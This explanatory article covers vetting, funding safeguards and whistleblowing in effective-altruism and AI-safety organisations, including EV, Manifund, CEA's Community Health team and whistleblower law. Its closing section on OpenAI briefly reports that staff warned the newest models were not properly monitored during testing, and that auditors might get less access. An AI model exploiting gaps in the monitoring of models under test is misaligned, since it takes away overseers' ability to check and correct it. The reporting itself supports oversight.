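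False signatures appeared on an open letter that FLI published in March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models. Sam Altman and Bill Gates were listed near the top, though neither had signed. FLI told the journalist Brandon Gorrell that it had removed both names and tightened its vetting. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Altman's name then reappeared and that the rapper Ja Rule's was also listed. Readers of the LessWrong post *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* spotted an entry for China's leader, Xi Jinping, that misspelled his country's name.

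The Future of Life Institute (FLI) stopped publishing new signatories' names when the list had more than 1,100, so that its checks could catch up. Elon Musk and many other prominent people really had signed, but several people who worked in AI told Gorrell they were shocked by some of the names and didn't trust any of it. One LessWrong reader estimated that confirming signatures by email would have delayed the famous names by 6 to 48 hours. FLI now confirms every signatory's email address, filters out duplicates and has a person review each entry. It marks a signature as verified only if it has contacted the signatory directly or found a public declaration.

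### Checks on donors

Under the Charity Commission's general guidance, trustees in England and Wales should know their donors. This means identifying who is giving, verifying their identity where the risk is high, understanding their business, and asking what they want from the charity. Trustees should also watch for anything unusual, such as a stranger who gives a large sum and then asks for part of it back. Charities are not expected to investigate everyone who puts a coin in a collection tin.

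Before FTX collapsed, EV had a policy on checking donors, but Zachary Robinson could not tell how much effort anyone had put into it. Under the new process, staff checked the background of everyone who gave more than $50,000 to EV or one of its projects, or seemed likely to. CEA had promised in 2021 to research donors at a lower threshold of $20,000 a year.

The staff searched for each donor in World-Check One, a commercial database that relies mainly on legal investigations and published reports of misconduct. They also considered what they had heard about the donor's character, even when nobody alleged a crime. EV kept a list of people whose money it would not take, and at least one project decided not to approach someone because of the new process. By October 2024 EV had not returned any donation over such concerns. Some fundraisers did not know everyone on the list, so they could in theory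 have spent months seeking money from a donor EV had already ruled out.

### How much does a warning mean?

Suppose, as an invented example, that many charities together check 4,000 large donors, and that 1 in 200 of these donors hides a fraud. The background check flags half of the donors who hide a fraud and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors hiding a fraud | 10 | 10 | 20 |
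| Honest donors | 199 | 3,781 | 3,980 |
| Total | 209 | 3,791 | 4,000 |

Only 10 of the 209 flagged donors, or about 5%, are hiding a fraud. The check is right about 95% of honest donors, but there are so many of them that its mistakes far outnumber the frauds it catches. A charity that publicly rejected everyone it flagged would insult about twenty honest donors for each one hiding a fraud.

A flag is therefore a reason to ask more questions. If the charities put the 209 donors through a second check that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag five of the frauds and about ten honest donors, so the chance that a donor flagged twice is a fraud rises to one in three. A conversation with the donor's former business partner might serve as that second check, but a second database that copies the same court records as the first would not, because it would repeat the same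 mistakes.

A clean result lowers the chance of a hidden fraud only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 380, because half of the frauds pass the check. A charity that treats the check as a guarantee and stops paying attention might be worse off than one that never ran it.

### Board members and staff

EV replaced every member of both its boards after FTX collapsed, and its new process for choosing trustees had eight parts. Current board members interviewed the candidate. The candidate declared conflicts of interest and listed anything that might cause controversy. EV asked CEA's Community Health team what it knew, gave the heads of its projects time to object, and checked the candidate's social media. It also spoke to a referee the candidate suggested and to former colleagues EV found independently.

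Asking people the candidate didn't name as referees is probably the most useful of these checks, because few people suggest a referee who dislikes them. While Bankman-Fried was on CEA's board, the colleagues who had quit Alameda would have been easy to find. A search of old posts might have helped the Center for Applied Rationality, whose volunteer had a record of trouble in earlier communities.

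EV also began to look for more experience of running organisations, where it had once favoured philosophy and familiarity with EA. Robinson thinks EA groups undervalue training in fields such as law and accounting. A colleague who agreed with him listed every major problem they knew EV had run into, and found that effective altruists had done better than outside experts about as often as the reverse. A reader replied that experts who arrive in the middle of a crisis have to work with what others left behind, so the list is weak evidence about hiring them earlier.

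These checks don't help if the employer already knows about a person's past misconduct and hires them anyway, as Manifund did with Caroline Ellison. The useful safeguard in that case is to limit what one employee can do alone.

### Controls on spending

EV's projects had a combined budget of more than $100 million, yet in 2022 some of them spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid. They were in effect using EV's general funds, which nobody had assigned to them. Robinson called this spending a clear mistake. EV also had no plan for a project running out of money.

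EV then set conditions on when projects could spend, improved its budgeting and required each project to keep enough money to run for a while without new donations. It hired more experienced finance staff, and the American charity changed its auditors. In late 2024 EV was still working on reconciliation, the routine matching of a charity's records against its bank statements. The Singularity Institute had lacked this kind of check fifteen years earlier.

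Charities must also report serious incidents, such as a significant loss of money. In its report on EV, the Charity Commission reminded all charities to do so immediately and not wait for their annual return. The rule covers only charities in England and Wales, and those that obey it do not face the choice that the Singularity Institute's board had to make.

### Applicants and grantees

When Manifund launched its regranting programme in 2023, it promised to check that each grant was legitimate, legal and in line with its mission. It expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation between regrantor and applicant. Manifund publishes every grant, so strangers can spot false claims, but publication can also embarrass honest applicants. One forum user noted that the risk is greater for people with unusual names, because anyone who searches for the name will find the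 grant. Manifund advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

Funders commonly ask applicants for references and grantees for progress reports, and each can reveal problems the other misses. A referee can confirm that an applicant really ran the laboratory on her CV, but doesn't know what she will do with the money. The grantee writes the progress report herself, so if she received $120,000 to build a dataset, she could describe progress without having collected anything. The funder should therefore ask to see the dataset. It could also pay $40,000 at the start and the rest in two instalments, to limit its loss if she never begins.

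One reader of Manifund's announcement suggested hiring someone full-time to collect information on applicants for all the regrantors and follow up with grantees. The fourteen regrantors, who are part-time volunteers, would then not each have to phone the same referee, and they would have a record of which applicants had disappointed an earlier funder.

### Applications written by machines

A careful ten-page proposal used to be evidence that the applicant cared enough to write it. A language model can now produce one in a minute, and an applicant can send slightly different versions to every funder in the field. Austin Chen says that Manifund gets many poor applications written by AI. Manifund runs proposals through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and uses the result to flag projects and make some less visible. Chen considers Pangram very helpful overall.

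Pangram also makes mistakes, and Chen accepted a forum user's argument that its 99.9% accuracy figure is overstated. He has disclosed that he personally invested $10,000 in Pangram, a small conflict of interest that donors can take into account.

The harder problem with detectors is that using AI to write is not dishonest in itself. A Chinese-speaking student sent Manifund a proposal written by AI, which put Chen off, but after some back and forth Chen gave him a small grant. If Manifund had rejected every flagged proposal, it would have turned him away for using a tool that helps people write in a second language. A fluent liar who types every word himself would pass the detector. A detector can help a funder decide what to read first, but someone still has to talk to the applicant and check a few of the claims.

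### Preparing for the donor nobody catches

Bankman-Fried would probably have passed a background check, as critics of such checks point out. World-Check and similar databases mostly contain people whom the authorities or journalists have already caught, and before November 2022 he was known mainly for his success. Robinson thinks that even EV's new process probably would not have discovered the fraud, and that discovering it would have taken at least an audit by financial experts.

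EV's greater attention to character might have worked slightly better, given what former colleagues had said about Bankman-Fried in 2018. But a charity that doubted a billionaire's honesty and had no proof would have found it very hard to turn down millions of dollars.

A charity can also limit how much it depends on any one donor, which is the best reply to the objection. This helps even if nobody detects wrongdoing, and it protects the charity if an honest donor runs out of money. EV had counted on millions more from FTX over the following years. One reader of Robinson's account pointed out that the cryptocurrency Ether lost about three-fifths of its value in the year before FTX failed, so an honest FTX might also have cut its giving sharply.

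In another invented example, a charity spends $1 million a year, receives 60% of it from one donor, and holds $500,000 in reserve. If the donor disappears, the reserve covers the $50,000 monthly shortfall for ten months. If the charity had capped the donor's share at 30% and raised the rest elsewhere, the same reserve would last twenty months. The charity would then have time to find new donors or to close properly, paying its staff and handing over its work.

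The calculation is too optimistic if the donor was a criminal, because a bankruptcy estate may also demand the return of last year's $600,000, which is more than the whole reserve. A careful charity might therefore keep part of a large gift from a new donor unspent for a year or two, particularly if the donor made the money quickly in a business that few people understand. It should not rely on money it has not yet received to hire anyone.

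Caps on how much of a charity's income can come from one donor are hard to apply in AI safety, because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's money. A charity that refused to take more than 30% of its income from Coefficient would often have to shrink, and the work it gave up might be worth more than the protection it gained. Reserves are more practical, but a forum user observed that a charity which could lose half its income without serious disruption is probably spending too little or raising money that others need more. If a donor restricts a gift to one project, the charity can't use it to rescue another. Manifund can freely spend only a small part of the money it holds. Austin Chen estimates that this part would keep its projects going for three to six months.

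Charities can start by limiting their dependence on newer donors, who have short track records. They could also limit their dependence on gifts of AI-company shares, since a fall in the market would hurt many donors at once, even if all were honest.

### What slower grants cost

Checks take time, and Manifund argues that the world would be better off if good projects could start weeks or months earlier. A rough calculation supports this for small grants. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $50,000 a year and one applicant in 200 is a fraud. Without checks, it will lose an average of $25,000 a year to fraud, so a check that catches half of the frauds will save $12,500. If the check delays every project by three weeks, the researchers will wait a total of 300 weeks. Even if they waste only a tenth of that time, the delay costs $60,000 at $2,000 a week.

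The hypothetical funder should check small grants lightly and spend its time on the people who could do more damage, such as a donor who provides a third of its budget, a trustee or anyone who can move money alone. A bad grant can also do harm beyond the money involved. FLI never paid Nya Dagbladet's foundation, but it still had to explain publicly that it opposed racism.

Some checks don't have to delay a grant. A funder can phone referees while its experts read the proposal. FLI could have moved its fifth step before its fourth without delaying payment to an honest applicant. The applicant would have waited longer for good news, which matters to someone deciding whether to leave a job. But FLI could have written in August that it liked the proposal and had not finished its checks.

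## How can a member report a concern, and who investigates it?

Background checks mostly find what is already in court records or newspapers, but colleagues often know more. Former staff of Alameda doubted Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018, and staff at the Center for Applied Rationality found a volunteer manipulative long before the center banned him. People in their position need to be able to report concerns to someone who can investigate and won't punish them for it.

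Suppose a researcher at an AI-safety charity notices that her director has told a funder the charity has nine employees, when it has five. She has six main options.

| Whom she tells | Who decides what happens | What stays confidential | What they can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager or the board | The director's superiors, usually the trustees | As much as an investigation allows | Open the files, question staff, dismiss people | The trustees may be the director's friends |
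| CEA's Community Health team | CEA staff | Usually her name, if she asks | Keep people out of CEA's events, advise other groups | Nobody has to answer the team's questions |
| A funder | The grantmaker | Often everything, even from the director | Demand accounts, stop payments | The director gets no chance to reply, or the charity closes and she loses her job |
| A regulator | Officials | Usually her name, unless a court needs it | Compel people to produce documents, impose penalties | The inquiry takes years, or the matter is outside its remit |
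| A journalist | The reporter and editors | Her name, if they agree | Publish | The details of the story give her away |
| The public | Whoever writes the post | Only what the writer leaves out | Publish | Errors, a libel suit, lost friends |

### Managers and boards

The people in charge of an organisation can usually find the facts fastest. A trustee, for example, could compare the director's claim with the payroll in an hour. But the people in charge may also have the most to lose from what they find.

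Effective Ventures (EV) had a whistleblowing policy before FTX collapsed, but it lacked clear procedures and some employees may not have known about it. EV then made the policy easier to find and named several contacts for staff. The contacts included a man and a woman, and varied in how involved they were in EA. Staff could write anonymously to either board, and those at the British charity could get independent advice. EV promised to protect identities where it could, but warned that an investigation or the law might require it to reveal them. Robinson had seen no abuse of the system by late 2024, though outsiders had sent some complaints of doubtful quality.

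In November and December 2022, EV also required its staff to get central approval for any public statement about FTX, because its lawyers feared that the other side would use careless remarks in court. EV relaxed the rule substantially in February 2023, but some staff were too scared or confused to speak more freely. Robinson is unsure whether the rule was a mistake, though he thinks it seriously hindered the community's efforts to understand what had happened. Employees who are encouraged to speak under one policy but restricted for legal reasons under another will probably follow the restriction.

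A later case at CEA is better evidence of how internal channels work. In autumn 2024 an employee sent HR a document of complaints about a colleague. Without her consent, he included a sexualised description of an assault she had suffered outside work. According to her account, *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, he also sent the document to the chief executive, his manager and two other colleagues. At least 11 of CEA's roughly 50 employees eventually had access to it. She learned of it only because one recipient told her informally and asked her not to tell HR.

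CEA did not investigate until she complained to its legal team in August 2025. An outside lawyer then concluded that the document was harassment, but CEA's own legal team had conducted the interviews and had not let her see the document. CEA issued a no-contact order, though the two worked in the same office and would still be invited to the same events. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act, and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

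Robinson apologised publicly for "substantial mistakes", including his own inaction. He said CEA had focused on the writer's complaints, which it had to keep confidential and assess without retaliation. As a result, he said, several staff members failed to recognise that the document itself was harmful. He said CEA should have investigated without waiting for her to act. She replied that a document shared with at least 11 people was not a confidential HR complaint.

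She is right about that. CEA could have assessed the man's complaints while restricting access to the document and telling her that it existed. A longer list of contacts would not have helped, because several of the people staff were supposed to tell already had the document.

After the appeal, the man left, and CEA hired an experienced HR manager and agreed to a settlement that let her speak publicly. By then she had told the board that she planned to publish her account, and she says she can't know whether the investigator's report or the prospect of publicity led CEA to do more.

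### The Community Health team

Anyone can bring a concern to CEA's Community Health team, including people who work for other organisations. The team tries to reduce the risk that members of the movement will harm one another, and to treat accused people fairly. It can talk to the accused person, warn event organisers, or keep someone out of CEA's conferences. It also advises others. For example, EV asked it what it knew about prospective trustees. It can't dismiss anyone from an independent charity, search their email or make them answer questions.

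Confidentiality further limits what the team can do. If a woman reports that a local group leader pressured her for sex and asks the team not to tell him, it can record her complaint and wait to see whether others come forward. But it can't ask him for his side without risking her anonymity. If the team acts without hearing from him, it may punish him for something he didn't do without telling him why, but if it waits, he may harm someone else.

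Critics have called the team both too powerful and too weak. One EA Forum user worried about what it passes on to grantmakers. People contact the team when something has gone wrong, so it may know about the one conference guest an applicant made uncomfortable but not about the fifty who liked him. A funder who hears only the complaint could turn him down without telling him why. Another user objected to any suggestion that a person's usefulness to the movement should count in his favour when the team judges how he treated someone, and asked how the team would measure usefulness.

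The more basic criticism is that the team is part of CEA and may have to judge CEA's managers, trustees, funders and friends. In 2021 a member of the team heard a complaint about a man who was a trustee of EV's British charity when the case became public. She told two colleagues the fuller story only in February 2023, after TIME published an article about sexual harassment in EA. The rest of the team heard it later.

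The team replied that since 2021 it had already added staff, which let it double-check more cases, and that its members now handed cases over more readily when they had a personal connection to the case. It made further changes after an internal review, and EV's trustees arranged for an outside firm to assess how it had handled the complaint. The team also pointed out that spending longer on each case leaves time for fewer of them.

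These remedies are sensible when one team member has a conflict of interest involving an accused person, but they do little about the team's dependence on CEA. The woman in the 2024 case wrote to Community Health when she heard about the document. As she understands it, the team tried to step in and CEA told it to stay out of an HR matter. There can be good reasons to keep HR cases separate, but the team can't act as a check on CEA's managers if they can exclude it. Complaints about CEA's leaders should go straight to someone outside its management, such as a trustee with no ties to those leaders or a law firm hired by the board.

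### Funders and regulators

Funders have more power over a charity than Community Health does. The grantmaker in the invented example could ask for payroll records and hold back the next payment until she gets them. But she may let the grant expire quietly instead, and the next funder will then hear the same false number. Funders are also poor judges of complaints about funders. When Julia Wise and two colleagues published the results of their 2023 reform project, one participant in the discussion said that no EA organisation "really owned" the job of investigating the movement's relationship with FTX. Open Philanthropy was a sort of competitor to FTX's fund, and CEA had taken FTX's money.

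The project called for more capacity to investigate people and organisations "where something shady might be happening", but its members had no time to build it themselves. A unit that does this work should have an endowment paid in advance, so that a funder under investigation could not withdraw support over an unwelcome report.

Regulators can compel people to produce evidence. Britain's Charity Commission used that power on Effective Ventures (EV), and California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Officials can act on a false statement to a donor or a missing bank record, but they can do much less about a group leader who humiliates people in "debugging" sessions, because much of what members of Leverage Research complained about may have been legal.

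### Journalists and public posts

Good journalists have editors, lawyers and experience of protecting sources. Publicity can also work quickly. Six days after Kelsey Piper reported on OpenAI's departure agreements in 2024, the company released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. But a member who talks to a journalist loses control of the story, and a journalist may not be interested in a dispute at a small charity.

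The remaining option is to post publicly about the concern. Posts about the Center for Applied Rationality's volunteer led to his ban in 2018. A post can also prompt others to come forward who had thought they were the only ones. But the writer can't subpoena evidence and usually has no editor. The argument over Ben Pace's 2023 post about Nonlinear exposed most of this method's weaknesses.

One obstacle to investigating a complaint is the time it takes. Pace spent hundreds of hours on his investigation. Few people can do this alongside a job, so whether anybody investigates depends on who is angry enough and has the time.

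Pace's refusal to give Nonlinear another week before publication drew the most criticism. In December 2023, a writer known as TracingWoodgrains argued on the EA Forum that Pace should have looked at the evidence Nonlinear was offering before he damaged its founders' reputations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, where Pace worked, defended the decision, arguing that the sources feared retaliation and that accused people can use requests for more time to stop a story from ever appearing.

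Pace should have given Nonlinear's founders the week they asked for, with a fixed date after which he would publish whatever they sent. The fear of endless delay is reasonable, given what happened to the outsider who wrote a history of Leverage, but a week is short after an investigation that had taken months. The founders had already talked to Pace and knew roughly what was coming, so they could have retaliated without the extra week. If an exposé contains 80 factual claims and each is 95% likely to be right, it will contain about four errors, and the accused are often the only people who can spot them.

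Pace honestly warned readers that he had looked for negative information, but an investigator can't count on them to look for the favorable information themselves.

Paying the sources was also controversial. They had taken a risk to help others, and he disclosed the payments. But payment can encourage a source to say what the investigator wants to hear, and the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters not to pay for access to news. US securities regulators do pay whistleblowers, sometimes millions of dollars, but only after a case has succeeded and brought in more than $1 million in penalties, so a false story earns nothing. A community fund could reduce the incentive to lie by covering a source's legal fees or lost wages whatever the investigation concludes.

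Nonlinear threatened to sue for libel. Such threats can silence people who are telling the truth, because even a weak case is expensive to defend against. But someone who believes that a post contains ruinous falsehoods has few other ways to stop it. Nonlinear's full reply came three months later, and many people who had read the accusations probably never read it.

### What the law protects

A whistleblower's legal protection can depend on whom she tells. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside AI-safety organisations.

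Employees are also limited in what they may report. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but the risks these staff feared were not yet illegal.

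California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, partly fills this gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no other law. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with suitable authority inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

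SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law doesn't protect the researcher at the small charity, because her employer doesn't build frontier models.

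The European Union's whistleblower directive protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example after officials have failed to act in time or when she has good reason to think the public faces imminent danger. American law has no general equivalent for AI workers.

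A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect staff and contractors who report serious dangers from AI to officials or within their companies. In October 2026, the National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass it. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the bill before passing it.

Even under a good law, an employee still has to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies discriminating against anyone. The timing is suspicious, but an employer can have a genuine reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained.

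### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the end of September 2026. Two had worked on its investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, and one of them was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third managed programmes on the safety team.

OpenAI accused the researchers of mishandling sensitive information and breaking its trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

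The researchers give a different account. The one who dealt with METR says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The programme manager says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. This explains why she still had access, but doesn't show whether she used it afterwards. The third researcher, who was working with other companies to make sure AI systems could still be monitored, believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

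In a letter published on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with a researcher then at Redwood Research, which also investigated the break-in. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages look bad and make it harder for either side to prove what the chats contained, but many people who care about privacy use them routinely.

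Both accounts remain allegations. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company can't let staff decide which technical secrets to share. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. But the company has given the public no way to check, and if it never clearly told an employee whose job was to talk to outside auditors what he could say, it put him in an impossible position. An independent lawyer could review the evidence and publish a conclusion about each researcher without revealing secrets.

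Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and requested answers by 13 November. They were in the minority party, so they could not force him to reply. Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Constantin, the executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, those employees reported their concern internally, as the law encourages, to executives who had a deadline to meet.

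### Getting advice first

Several groups help AI-company staff before they decide whether to speak. The National Whistleblower Center offers guides to their rights and a service for finding a lawyer. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously, without sharing confidential material. For example, an engineer can ask whether a test result is alarming before she risks her job by reporting it.

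Psst, another non-profit, lets people deposit information in a digital safe. Its staff can look for others who have reported something similar, so that nobody has to come forward alone. This could help with the problem Community Health faces when a single complainant wants to stay anonymous, but only if another person with a similar concern also knows about the safe.

A worried employee is usually better off talking to her own lawyer before a friend at a safety organisation. What she tells the lawyer to get legal advice is generally privileged, but a court can order her friend to testify.
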